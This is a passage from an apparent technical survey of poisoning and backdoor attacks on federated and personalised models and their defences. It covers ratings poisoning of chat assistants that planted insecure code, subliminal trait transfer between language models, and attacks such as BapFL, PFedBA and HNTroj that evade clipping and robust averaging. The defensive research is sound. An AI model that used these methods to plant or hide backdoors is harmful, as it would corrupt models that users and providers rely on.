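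Much of the benefit seems to come from the random weights. Ordinary adaptation from the same blended starting point did about as well on Omniglot, except for one user, and reduced attack success on mini-ImageNet to 30%. Like RoRA's settings, the proportion δ is hard to tune without knowing the trigger. On Omniglot, the backdoor survived when δ was 0.6, and clean accuracy was about three points lower at 0.2 than at 0.4.

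### Clipping

The server can also restrict updates before averaging them. Clipping shortens any update whose length ‖δᵢ‖ exceeds a limit S:

δᵢ ← δᵢ × min(1, S/‖δᵢ‖)

With a length limit of S, an attacker's update can move the average of n updates by at most S/n, however much the attacker boosts it. Sun and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 updates a round and one attacker in every round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' sevens as ones. Limits of 3, 5 and 10 allowed the attacker to move the average by up to 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33 a round. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of clean accuracy, while a limit of 5 stopped it only when they also added a little random noise to the updates. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the limit had to be close to the length of honest updates. Users with unusual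 data may well send longer updates, and a tight limit would slow learning from them.

Repeated rounds add up. Suppose that in each round honest training undoes a fraction r of the displacement the attacker has achieved so far. The displacement then settles where the two effects balance, at

S/(n r)

With S/n = 0.1 and r = 0.05, that is 2. For an idle parameter, like the one in the earlier toy model, r is zero, so the displacement can reach 10 after 100 rounds.

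Larger rounds do not slow a persistent attacker who controls many accounts. If a fraction p of all accounts is hostile, a round of n users contains pn hostile accounts on average. Each can move the model by up to S/n, so together they can move it by up to pS, regardless of n. A service should therefore make fake accounts hard to create. In the digit experiments, attacks were much weaker when fewer than 1% of users were hostile.

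Later attackers adapted to clipping. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) reports attacks with carefully tuned update sizes that passed all five defences it tested, perhaps by inserting the backdoor slowly over several rounds. In *FTA* (2023), clipping undermined older attacks on three image datasets, but a new attack needed much smaller updates and succeeded despite clipping. Clipping was also less effective on text. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), it left attack success at 60% to 70% on three tasks with Reddit comments. An operator can tighten the limit and add more noise, but in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) the settings that stopped the attack also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task. Clipping is still worth using because it takes little computation and, in any large round, prevents the sudden replacement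 seen in the 2020 experiments, but it can't be the only protection against someone who takes part repeatedly.

### Robust averaging

The server can combine updates using an average that extreme values barely affect, instead of shortening them. For each parameter, it can take the median of the proposed changes or a trimmed mean, which drops the few highest and lowest values before averaging. If nine users propose a change of 0 and an attacker proposes 100, the mean is 10 and the median is 0. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) lists the median and the trimmed mean among the standard defences against backdoors.

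The median works better than clipping for a parameter that honest users have no reason to change. If they all propose an update of 0, the median is also 0 in every round as long as attackers are a minority, whereas clipping lets attackers make a small change each round. Real updates are noisier, so attackers can hide small changes within the normal variation among honest users' updates.

The median can ignore what a minority of users need. This matters more in personalised systems than elsewhere, because the shared starting model should serve different people, and robust averaging discounts updates that differ from most others. Suppose 60% of users need no change to some parameter and 40% need it to rise by 1. The mean moves it by 0.4, which is close enough for adaptation to reach a good value for every user. The median doesn't move it at all, so the shared model learns nothing from the minority.

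Some defences combine these methods. *DOPA* (2025) describes one that suppresses updates far from the median, and another, FLAME, that sorts updates into clusters, clips them and adds noise. A service can also restrict users to changing part of the model.

### Inspecting updates, and why encryption gets in the way

An operator who can see individual updates can look for any that are unusually long, point in an odd direction or closely resemble those of other accounts. The server can also apply a suspicious update to a test copy and run the behavioural probes described earlier. Detection is hard in a personalised system because honest users also differ in their faces, languages or habits. *Sibai* introduces a detector that learns from a few examples, and describes existing defences as weak at telling poisoning from genuine oddities in a user's data.

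Many federated systems prevent the server from seeing individual updates, because an update can reveal the data it was computed from. Under secure aggregation, devices hide their updates by adding random numbers that cancel in the sum. If two users want to send 2 and 5, they agree on a random number such as 40, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The server receives 42 and −35, and learns only that the total is 7. It cannot measure an update's length, sort the updates to find a median, or test them individually. *Meta Federated Learning* (2021) argues that the promise of privacy rules out inspecting updates even when they are not hidden this way, so an attacker can submit any values without being flagged.

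Clipping can still work if each device clips its own update and attaches a cryptographic proof that the result is within the limit. The proof is necessary because an attacker who controls a device can lie about having clipped its update. Sun and colleagues mention such proofs, but in 2019 researchers were still looking for efficient ones.

The server could also encrypt updates within groups and compare the groups' totals. With 1,000 users in 20 groups of 50, it can take the median of 20 totals. But if 1% of accounts are hostile, about 8 of the 20 groups will contain at least one attacker, and the median becomes unreliable when half do. Smaller groups resist attackers better but hide each user less well. Whatever encryption it uses, the server can and should probe the combined model before sending it out.

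### Poisoning through ratings

Most people who use a chat assistant never send it a model update, but they do rate its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A provider may use those ratings for preference tuning, which makes well-rated kinds of answer more likely. Users don't write the answers they rate, so ratings seem like a weak way to change the claims in a model's answers.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found a way around this. Their attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the false one whenever it appears. The choice has to be random because the attacker can't upvote a false answer the model never gives, and upvoting one it always gives would reinforce little. They tested only the random-choice step on GPT-5, which gave the false answer in 43% of trials.

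They then trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 ratings, of which 200 were poisoned.

| What the attacker planted | Chose the attacker's answer from two options | Gave it in free text |
|---|---|---|
| A fictional animal exists | 51% to 65%, up from 5% | No effect at this scale |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No effect at this scale |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

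The false facts appeared almost only when the model had to choose between two answers. With 5,000 poisoned ratings in a set of 10,000, it gave the false answer in only 16% of free responses. The insecure code is more worrying because people do ask assistants to write code. The model could already produce both the secure and the insecure pattern, so the ratings only had to make the insecure one more likely, which is probably easier than training the model to state that an invented animal exists.

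Honest ratings only partly diluted the attack. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings on other subjects can't cancel the false claim because they don't contradict it.

The figures above come from the training method KTO, which trains on separate upvotes and downvotes. The effect was far weaker with DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. It was about 11% on two-option questions and 5% in free text, although the paper calls this comparable.

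A provider can limit the number of ratings it uses from each account, much as a server clips updates. With a limit of five, 100 poisoned ratings would take 20 accounts. The provider can also discard ratings of answers that only repeat a sentence from the prompt, which would catch the published attack but probably not a reworded version. Coordinated accounts remain a problem. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical travel assistant that learns from ratings, where a network of fake accounts gives five stars whenever the assistant picks a fraudulent airline seller.

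Some developers already limit how they use ratings in training, for reasons other than security. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in production, found that people tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and that models of their ratings favoured long answers over clarifying questions. After a failed experiment, the developers ruled out optimising directly for these signals and used them only as extra scores when ranking candidate answers. This should weaken an attacker's influence but doesn't eliminate it. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points to training on rewards that a fixed rule computes, such as whether an answer is correct. This process uses no outside ratings that an attacker could poison, but it works only where a rule can judge the answer.

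### Training on the outputs of adapted models

A provider may also want to train the next shared model on text from users' adapted versions, after filtering out anything objectionable. Filtering may not be enough, because a model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs never mention the trait. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. In one of their experiments, a "teacher" model with a favourite animal wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on the numbers came to prefer the same animal.

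A shared starting point helps to explain this. Let the student have parameters θ and the teacher θ + Δ, where Δ is small. On any set of inputs, their outputs differ by roughly JΔ, where J is the matrix that says how outputs respond to parameters. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by αJᵀJΔ, and the overlap of this step with Δ is

α ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. To this approximation the student moves towards the teacher whatever the inputs are about, and other traits that came with Δ may follow. In a personalised system, users' versions share their starting point by design.

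van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment with 10,000 filtered examples per teacher. One Qwen model named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers after training on a suitable teacher's numbers, and in 0.06% after training on an ordinary model's numbers. The filter had little to find: for one animal they examined closely, a simple classifier could barely tell the teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. The effect varied a lot, however. It was weaker with chess moves, ran backwards for some animals, and was almost absent in a third model family, Ministral.

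Researchers dispute how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depends on the adapter's rank and disappears when training updates all the weights. It also depended on the prompt: a preference for wolves appeared in 50% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt, not far above the original 9%. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find transfer when all the weights were trained, though in a model of only 160 million parameters. Even if the effect is specific to LoRA, services that give each user a LoRA adapter would still be at risk, and using the same system prompt in training and in use makes the effect more likely.

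Tang and colleagues also found that transfer does not require a common starting point but is much stronger with one. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control, by a median of 35 percentage points. When they had the same initial weights but saw the original training data in a different order, 47% did, by a median of 6 points. When both the weights and the order differed, 19% did, by a median of less than 1 point.

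The amount of data that subliminal learning needs gives some protection. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples, which is more than a single user's version would normally contribute. Each student in these experiments also learned from only one teacher. A service that pooled text from thousands of users' versions would dilute any one user's influence, and it is unclear how much would remain.

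The protection is weaker if the provider trains on the adapted models' probabilities for each next word instead of their finished text. In that setting, Tang and colleagues got about 90% of the full effect from a few hundred distinct texts, each used many times. Some federated defences train a new shared model in a similar way. In FedDF, which *DOPA* describes, the server trains on the outputs of the users' models on public data instead of averaging their weights. Such a method stops an attacker from boosting an update, but it could still pass on traits.

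A trait that enters the shared model through a user's update may also persist. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained successive generations of models on each other's outputs and found that a trait which reached the first student faded only slowly. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes STIFLE and reports that it can find and prevent such transfer without harming the intended task, though the evidence so far comes only from that paper.

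The safest choice is to leave users' adapted versions out of the shared model's training and generate any training text with the unadapted model. A provider that trains on the adapted versions' outputs should also train a control model on the unadapted model's outputs, then compare the two trained models on a wide range of questions. The questions should cover more than the suspected trait, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a preference in the teacher, the model that generates the training text, can also strengthen related preferences in the student trained on that text.

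## Choosing which parts of the model users share

Clipping and robust averaging limit how far a user's update can move the shared model. A designer can also limit which parameters an update can change by keeping some of them on each user's device.

### Three ways to divide a model

An image classifier has two main parts. The feature extractor, which is most of the network, turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The output layer turns the features into a label. In the simplest design, users share both:

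photo → shared feature extractor → shared output layer → label

When users share updates to the whole model, as they usually do in federated systems built on MAML or Reptile, a dishonest user can change both what other people's models detect in a photo and which label those models give it.

With partial sharing, the output layer never leaves the user's device:

photo → shared feature extractor → private output layer → label

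A dishonest user can still change which features other users' models compute, but not how those models turn features into labels. Some systems instead keep the batch-normalisation layers private. These small layers throughout the network rescale the signals passing through it.

In the third design, the server holds a hypernetwork and a descriptor for each user, a short list of numbers that the server learns during training:

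user's descriptor → shared hypernetwork → that user's whole model

photo → that user's whole model → label

In this design, the hypernetwork generates every weight in every user's model, and users' updates train the hypernetwork. A dishonest user can therefore indirectly influence all the weights of all the other models. The design may still look like the most private of the three, because each user can have a different classifier.

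### What private layers stop

Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, tested four backdoor attacks against six personalised methods in 600 experiments. They used FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters from 200 writers, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, which they divided among 100 users. One user was hostile (0.5% of users on FEMNIST and 1% on CIFAR-10). That user took part in every tenth round and could tamper only with their own training images. Three of the attacks added a trigger to half of those images: a small grid in the corner, a faint Hello Kitty picture over the whole image, or a wave pattern. The fourth used unusual images as the trigger, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes.

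Partial sharing gave the best protection. With FedRep, which keeps the output layer private, the Hello Kitty trigger worked less than 20% of the time and the other triggers less than 10%. FedBN, which keeps the batch-normalisation layers private, kept the success rate of all four attacks below 20% on the larger of the two networks tested on CIFAR-10. Methods that share the whole model gave little or no protection. On the larger network, the Hello Kitty trigger worked 97.5% of the time under ordinary federated training and 95.6% under Ditto, which trains a separate model for each user but keeps it close to the shared one. pFedMe, which also shares the whole model, seemed more resistant, but attack success rose by about 15% when users trained twice as long in each round.

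Ordinary adaptation did not help either. Even 50 passes over a user's clean images left attack success unchanged, perhaps because each user had too few images to overwrite the backdoor.

FedRep's shared feature extractor had learned the trigger. When Qin and colleagues plotted its features, most triggered images formed a separate cluster. Honest users' output layers were not trained on that cluster, so they had not learned to give it the attacker's label. Keeping output layers private therefore leaves part of the backdoor in the shared weights but removes the link between the trigger and the attacker's label.

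FedBN's protection depends on users having different data. When every user had the same mix of images, their private layers became more alike, and on the larger network the protection disappeared. *BapFL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) later tested three other combinations of data and network and found that FedBN provided almost no defence even when users' data differed. The output layer is therefore the better part to keep private.

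### Simple-Tuning

Qin and colleagues turned this finding into a defence for systems that share the whole model. Once federated training has ended, each user does the following on their own device:

1. Freeze the feature extractor.
2. Replace the output layer's weights with fresh random values.
3. Train only the output layer on the user's own clean examples. The experiments used ten passes over the data.

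The second step is essential, as these attack success rates on CIFAR-10 show:

| Network and trigger | No defence | Output layer retrained from its old weights | Simple-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network, grid | 89.2% | 90.1% | 39.3% |
| Larger network, Hello Kitty | 97.5% | 97.4% | 47.2% |
| Smaller network, grid | 76.5% | 71.0% | 6.4% |
| Smaller network, Hello Kitty | 76.7% | 77.1% | 13.8% |

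Clean accuracy rose by two to three points in these four cases. After Ditto training, clean accuracy rose on the larger network and fell by about a point on the smaller one. Simple-Tuning takes little compute and needs no cooperation from the server, so it is worth using wherever users have enough labelled examples to train an output layer. But on the larger network, nearly half of the attacks still worked after Simple-Tuning, even though the attacker did not try to evade it.

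### An attack on the shared features

Ye and colleagues designed BapFL, an attack that works even when users keep their output layers private. Older attacks fail against partial sharing because the attacker's output layer learns to recognise the trigger, and nobody else receives that layer. BapFL trains the attacker's output layer only on clean images and uses triggered images to change only the feature extractor. The extractor learns to give triggered images the features of the attacker's chosen class, so an honest user's output layer labels them as that class. The attacker can't see other users' output layers, so BapFL adds small random changes to the attacker's output layer during training, which makes the attack work with a wider range of output layers.

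Two of the 50 users in the experiments were hostile. Once the model had become accurate, both took part in every round, and each round had only five participants, so they sent 40% of the updates. Unlike the attacker in the 2023 comparison, they also controlled their own training procedure. BapFL succeeded on 94% of triggered images in MNIST (handwritten digits), 81% in Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and 59% in CIFAR-10 (photographs). The best older attack's success rates were 57, 42 and 36 percentage points lower. With one hostile user, who sent a fifth of the updates, BapFL's success rates were 90%, 74% and 54%.

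The attack is weaker when users have very different data, because their output layers differ more. On digits, its success rate fell from nearly 100% when classes were divided fairly evenly among users to 47% when they were divided most unevenly. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 68% to 18%. Sharing fewer layers also weakens attacks but eventually makes the model less accurate. In an 11-layer network, sharing six layers instead of seven reduced the older attacks' success by over 40% and clean accuracy by about 1%, but BapFL still succeeded 59% of the time.

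Ye and colleagues tested six defences on the digits:

| Defence | BapFL's success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 98.6% |
| Clipping, at the tightest limit tested | 46.1% | 95.7% |
| Median | 46.8% | 98.5% |
| Trimmed mean, at the stronger of two settings | 52.9% | 98.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 9.2% | 97.1% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 94.6% | 98.7% |
| Simple-Tuning | 88.7% | 98.1% |

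Simple-Tuning fails here because a new output layer still learns to recognise the target class's features, and triggered images now have those features. The matching-network defence from the previous section probably has the same weakness, since it also relies on the shared features.

Multi-Krum, which averages only the updates closest to one another, was by far the most effective of these defences. The server had been told the exact number of attackers, which a real operator would not know. Even with this advantage, BapFL's success rate against Multi-Krum rose to 70.6% when the attackers kept their poisoned weights close to honestly trained ones. The server-side defences might do better in larger rounds, where two attackers would send a much smaller share of the updates.

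### A trigger that survives honest adaptation

*Lurking in the shadows* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents PFedBA, an attack that adjusts the trigger as well as the model. Like P-Trojan, it searches for a trigger whose gradient lines up with that of honest training, so a user's adaptation on clean data tends to preserve the backdoor. It also looks for a pattern that the model already tends to misclassify as the target class. The attackers then need to change the weights less, and their updates look more like honest ones.

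There were 100 users, of whom 10% were hostile, and ten took part in each round. Lyu and colleagues tested ten personalised methods on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes of photographs) and N-BaIoT, a collection of network traffic from household devices. PFedBA succeeded at least 82% of the time in all 40 combinations, with little effect on clean accuracy. The methods included two based on MAML. The results for FedRep, the most resistant method in the 2023 comparison, were:

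| Data | Best of five older attacks | PFedBA |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 37.9% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.7% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.3% | 99.9% |
| N-BaIoT | 94.8% | 100% |

The middle column is as worrying as the last, because older attacks did far better against FedRep here than in Qin and colleagues' experiments, where only one user was hostile. The triggers here were also larger. On CIFAR-10, the trigger was an 8-by-8 block in the centre of a 32-by-32 image, while Qin and colleagues used a 3-by-3 grid in the corner. A private output layer can stop a lone attacker with a small trigger, but it should not be the main defence when one user in ten may be hostile.

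The study tested four defences on the server: Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, FLAME and DnC, which discards the updates that stand out most. It also tested two defences that users run themselves: Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger and then train the model to ignore it, and Neural Attention Distillation, which tries to repair the trained model. With FedRep on Fashion-MNIST, PFedBA still succeeded 77% to 92% of the time, depending on the defence. The tests did not include Simple-Tuning. When 5% of users were hostile, the attack's success rate stayed above 70% on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

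The attacker's pattern covers 6% of a photograph, or 13% of a Fashion-MNIST image, so a person could easily see it. It could still go unnoticed in a service that processes images automatically. These results do not carry over directly to language models, where the private part is usually an adapter inside the network rather than an output layer. None of these studies tested that arrangement.

### How one hypernetwork reaches every user

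A small example shows why users of a hypernetwork are not separate. Suppose each user's model has a single weight, which the hypernetwork computes as

θᵢ = a + b vᵢ

where vᵢ is user i's descriptor and a and b are shared. A hostile user with descriptor v_c reports that their own weight should change by D. A training step of size η then moves a by ηD and b by ηv_cD. User i's weight moves by

η(1 + vᵢv_c)D

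If v_c is 1, a user's model changes by 2ηD when their descriptor is also 1, by ηD when it is 0, and not at all when it is −1. The attacker does not need to know other users' descriptors. Real hypernetworks have many more parameters, but a change to the shared ones still affects other users' models, some more than others.

*How to Backdoor HyperNetwork in Personalized Federated Learning?* (Lai, Phan and colleagues, 2022) presents HNTroj, an attack that exploits this weakness. The attacker first trains one complete backdoored model. Round after round, every hostile account sends the server an update to move that account's own model part of the way towards the backdoored one. Ordinary poisoning is less effective because each hostile account trains separately and pulls the hypernetwork in a slightly different direction.

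The experiments had 100 users with images from two classes each. Average attack success on CIFAR-10 depended on the number of hostile users:

| Hostile users out of 100 | Ordinary data poisoning | HNTroj |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6% | 43.9% |
| 5 | 17.9% | 64.0% |
| 10 | 29.9% | 70.4% |
| 20 | 50.6% | 75.7% |

Clean accuracy was about six points lower than without an attack, but there was no sudden drop that an operator might notice. The attacker had 10,000 images for training the backdoored model, while the 100 users had 40,000 between them, an average of 400 each. An attacker with no more data than an ordinary user would probably do worse.

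Standard robust averaging is poorly suited to this design. In ordinary federated learning, all updates in a round start from the same shared model, so the server can compare them. Here each user starts from a different model, and honest updates naturally differ in size and direction. Lai and colleagues therefore applied their defences to the changes each update would cause in the hypernetwork. Discarding the longest and shortest changes reduced attack success by about 40% on average with one to ten hostile users. With 15 to 20 hostile users, the attack still succeeded 52% to 71% of the time. Discarding 40% of the changes also reduced clean accuracy from about 80% to 62%.

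Clipping the changes and adding random noise also left some users exposed. With one hostile user, the trigger worked more than 40% of the time against 10 honest users' models on CIFAR-10 and 22 on Fashion-MNIST. An operator who monitors only average attack success could miss these users, so tests should cover models generated from many descriptors.

A safer arrangement is to train the hypernetwork on data the provider controls and then freeze it. Users can still supply the input it uses to generate their models, as in the phone design described earlier, but they can no longer change the hypernetwork.

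### When more collaboration lowers error

Keeping more of the model private limits attackers, but it also limits what users can learn from one another. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, analyse this trade-off. Each honest user i tries to minimise

(1 − λ) Lᵢ(θ) + λ L_H(θ)

where Lᵢ is the loss on the user's own data and L_H is the average loss of all honest users. The collaboration level λ (not the boosting factor of the previous section) runs from 0, where users train alone, to 1, where they all want the same model. Nobody knows which users are honest, so a robust average has to stand in for L_H. Its error grows with the share of attackers and with the differences among honest users.

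The simplest case is a user who wants to estimate an average from m noisy measurements with variance σ². Let v = σ²/m be the expected squared error of working alone, h the typical squared difference between one honest user's true average and that of all honest users, and κ a measure of how far attackers can distort the robust average. For a typical user in a large group, the paper's upper bound on the expected squared error is proportional to

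(1 + κ)(v + h)λ² − 2vλ + v

It is lowest at

λ* = v/(v + h) × 1/(1 + κ)

More collaboration lowers the bound up to λ*, because other people's data reduce the noise, but raises it beyond that point, because other people's differences and the attackers' influence then affect the user's model too much. The first factor falls when users have plenty of data or differ greatly, and the second falls as the number of attackers grows. Allouah and colleagues set κ = f/(n − 2f), where f of the n users are hostile, when comparing the theory with simulations. The second factor is then about 0.99 when 1% of users are hostile, 0.89 at 10% and 0.67 at 25%, and it approaches zero as the hostile share nears half.

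One simulation had 600 users with 20 measurements each, σ = 15 and h = 4, so v was 11.25. Without attackers, λ* is 0.74. With 150 attackers, it is 0.49, and the formula predicts an error 49% lower than working alone. In the simulation, the best collaboration level roughly halved the error. Full collaboration (λ = 1) would not have helped, because the expression above is then 11.6, slightly more than the 11.25 for working alone (λ = 0). If each user had 200 measurements, λ* would be only 0.15.

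For classifiers that choose between two labels, the paper derives a rougher rule:

λ* ≈ (√(d/m) − Φ) / ((f/n) G²), limited to values between 0 and 1

Here d measures the complexity of the model, m is the number of examples per user, Φ is how much the user's data differs from everyone's, and G² is how much honest users' gradients differ from each other. If Φ is larger than √(d/m), the user should train alone even if nobody is hostile. The rule omits constants, and its proof assumes a loss with a single minimum, which deep networks don't have, so it shows only the direction in which each quantity shifts the choice.

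Experiments with 20 users, on handwritten digits and phishing detection data, support that direction. With nine hostile users, accuracy under full collaboration fell below 50% despite robust averaging. On the digits, an intermediate level of collaboration was best when there were three or six hostile users and each user had little data.

These results concern only accuracy, and the attackers in these experiments tried to spoil the model for everyone by reversing the sign of what they sent. A backdoor can leave accuracy intact, so a high λ* doesn't mean that sharing is safe. An operator can choose λ by comparing accuracy at several values on held-out examples, but backdoors need a separate test.

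### A decision table

The λ* values in the table come from the formula for averages, using invented values for v (4 where users have little data, 0.25 where they have plenty) and h (4 where users differ, 0.25 where they are similar). The recommended designs are judgements based on these numbers and the backdoor experiments. In BapFL's tests, 4% of the accounts sent 40% of the updates, so the operator should take the share of attackers to be the largest share of updates they could send in any round. If that share could reach a quarter, the operator should first make it harder for attackers to join. Every design still needs clipping and behavioural probes.

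| Each user's data | Users | About 1% of updates hostile | About 25% of updates hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Similar | λ* = 0.93. Share the whole model and finish with Simple-Tuning | λ* = 0.63. Share only the feature extractor and combine updates with a robust average |
| Little | Different | λ* = 0.49. Share the feature extractor and keep output layers private. Use a hypernetwork only if the provider trains it or has vetted every participant | λ* = 0.33. Share fewer layers, and accept updates only from vetted users |
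| Plenty | Similar | λ* = 0.49. Share the feature extractor and keep output layers private | λ* = 0.33. Freeze a vetted feature extractor and let users train the rest alone |
| Plenty | Different | λ* = 0.06. Let users adapt a vetted starting model alone, and accept no updates | λ* = 0.04. Do the same |

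## Screening the examples a user's model adapts to

Users who separately adapt a vetted starting model are safe from one another's updates, but a few bad examples can still spoil a user's version. Many of the examples come from other people. A company enrolling staff in a face recogniser may accept photographs by email, and a clinic adapting a model to recognise a rare disease may have to download scans that somebody else labelled. If those examples are bad, the user is the victim, unlike a customer who uploads harmful data on purpose.

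### Tampering with one input or with the examples

Let S be the adaptation examples, θ the shared starting model, and A(θ, S) the user's version that adaptation produces. Some attackers can tamper only with a single test input x, whose correct label is y. Such an attacker looks for a small change δ that makes the finished model wrong:

maximise L(A(θ, S); x + δ, y) over δ, with |δ| ≤ ε

L is the loss, and ε limits the change to each pixel so that a person won't notice it. The model does not change, so the attack affects only that input.

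An attacker who can reach the adaptation examples looks for an altered set S′:

maximise Σ L(A(θ, S′); x, y) over S′, with at most k examples altered and no pixel changed by more than ε

The sum includes inputs that the user submits later and the attacker never touches, so a single act of tampering can affect every later answer.

The second problem is harder to solve. The attacker doesn't know the user's future inputs, so Xu and colleagues use the clean adaptation examples in their place. The attacker must also work out how each pixel affects the adapted model. In the earlier one-parameter example, the user's version moved by a fixed fraction of the shift in one example. In a real network adapted with MAML, every example influences every step, and each step influences the next. The attacker then needs gradients of gradients, as in meta-training, which standard software can compute. The attack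 chooses which images to alter by finding the most damaging one, keeping it, and then looking for the most damaging addition.

### The 2020 experiments

Xu and colleagues ran this white-box attack on mini-ImageNet and Omniglot. The model adapted to 25 images, five from each of five classes. On mini-ImageNet, the attack could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. On Omniglot, it could change a pixel by 30% of the range from black to white, which a person would probably notice. For mini-ImageNet, they kept only tasks on which the model scored over 55% before the attack.

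The table gives MAML's accuracy on test images that nobody had altered:

| Adaptation images altered, out of 25 | mini-ImageNet, 1 step | mini-ImageNet, 10 steps | Omniglot, 1 step | Omniglot, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.5% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 48.2% | 56.6% | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 51.2% | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| 5 | 25.6% | 40.6% | 77.8% | 80.9% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 22.8% | 61.4% | 62.4% |
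| None, but with random starting weights | 23.4% | 27.5% | 46.6% | 54.4% |

The last row shows how the same network would perform for a user without meta-learning. On mini-ImageNet, ten altered images cancelled the whole benefit of the shared starting model, and accuracy after one adaptation step was worse than guessing among five classes. On Omniglot, the model still did better than the random start, even with ten altered images.

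Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. With noise on ten images, accuracy on mini-ImageNet after one step was still 62.2%. An operator who tests a system with noisy examples therefore learns little about how it will perform on crafted ones.

Longer adaptation weakened the attack on mini-ImageNet. In the toy example it should do the opposite, because each example has more influence as adaptation continues. Xu and colleagues call the effect intriguing but do not explain it. Their attack ran for 100 rounds in every setting, which may be too few to attack ten adaptation steps as effectively as one. If so, an attacker with more computing time would regain some of the lost effectiveness, so the number of steps is not a dependable defence.

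When the attacker altered all five images of a class, the MAML model recognised only about 10% of new images from that class. Altering only one class's images also reduced accuracy on another class whose images were untouched, most clearly after a single adaptation step. SNAIL, which reads the examples as part of its input, was vulnerable to both attacks. In prototype networks, altering one class hardly affected the others, because each prototype is the average of its own class's examples. An operator using a prototype network can therefore concentrate on the classes that contain doubtful examples, while an operator using MAML has reason to test every class if even one example is doubtful.

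A user with enough trusted examples set aside for testing can easily detect a fall in overall accuracy. With 75 test images, the standard error of a 63% score is about 5.6 points, so a drop to 48% is easy to notice. But few people who adapt a model from 25 examples have another 75 to test it with, and with ten test images the standard error is about 15 points, as large as the drop.

### When the model's weights are secret

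The white-box assumption fails for many commercial services. Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, tested what an attacker can do without the target's weights. Their main system, Simple CNAPs, uses a small hypernetwork to turn the adaptation examples into settings that rescale the image features, then compares new images with stored examples much as a prototype network does.

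They compared two attacks. In the first, the attacker crafts all the altered images together by solving the problem above. In the second, the attacker alters test inputs one by one to fool a finished model, then places these ordinary adversarial images among the adaptation examples. The second attack takes much less computation because it does not require gradients through adaptation.

With full knowledge of the model, the jointly crafted images were far more damaging. These are accuracies on new images when the attacker altered 20% of the examples in every class:

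| Images | No attack | Jointly crafted | Ordinary adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 52.2% | 14.8% | 42.8% |
| Aircraft | 78.5% | 7.2% | 65.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 64.6% | 13.5% | 51.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 90.3% | 68.9% | 85.8% |

Most of this advantage disappeared when Oldewage and colleagues crafted images on one model and used them against another, which had a similar network trained on the same data but lacked the rescaling. On CIFAR-100, with half of the examples altered, jointly crafted images cut the first model's accuracy from 54.5% to 3.6%, but the second model's only from 40.1% to 28.9%. Ordinary adversarial images reduced the second model's accuracy about as much, to 29.9%. In another test, with 20% of the examples altered, the second model's accuracy fell from 55.1% to 51.7% with the joint attack and to 48.4% with ordinary images. The researchers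 tried several ways to make the jointly crafted sets transfer better, but none gave a clear advantage over ordinary images.

Keeping the weights secret is worthwhile because it turned a devastating attack into one that lowered accuracy by a few points when a fifth of the examples were bad. But an attacker can learn some of the same information from a service's answers. When the attacker first relabelled the adaptation images with the second model's predictions, the joint attack reduced that model's accuracy from 43.9% to 19.2%, and ordinary images reduced it to 21.4%. The attacker needed only the predicted labels, so hiding the model's confidence scores would not have prevented this. An outsider could probably collect such labels by opening an account and adapting its model to similar images. A limit on queries would slow this only slightly, because adaptation sets contain at most a few hundred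 images.

Keeping the weights secret also fails if the provider built the service on a public base model and left the feature extractor unchanged, because the attacker can then use the same extractor to craft images. Some attacks do not depend on the weights. Anyone can send a photograph with the wrong name attached, or put a misleading sentence into a document that a chat assistant later remembers.

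### Backdoors in correctly labelled examples

Liu, Jia and colleagues found in *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?* (2024) that planting a backdoor is harder with a handful of examples than with a large training set. In older attacks, the poisoned images have features close to those of clean images. With so few examples, the model learns either the class or the trigger, but seldom both. These attacks are also easy to spot, because a user looking through 25 pictures will notice a wolf labelled as a bowl or the same odd patch on several images.

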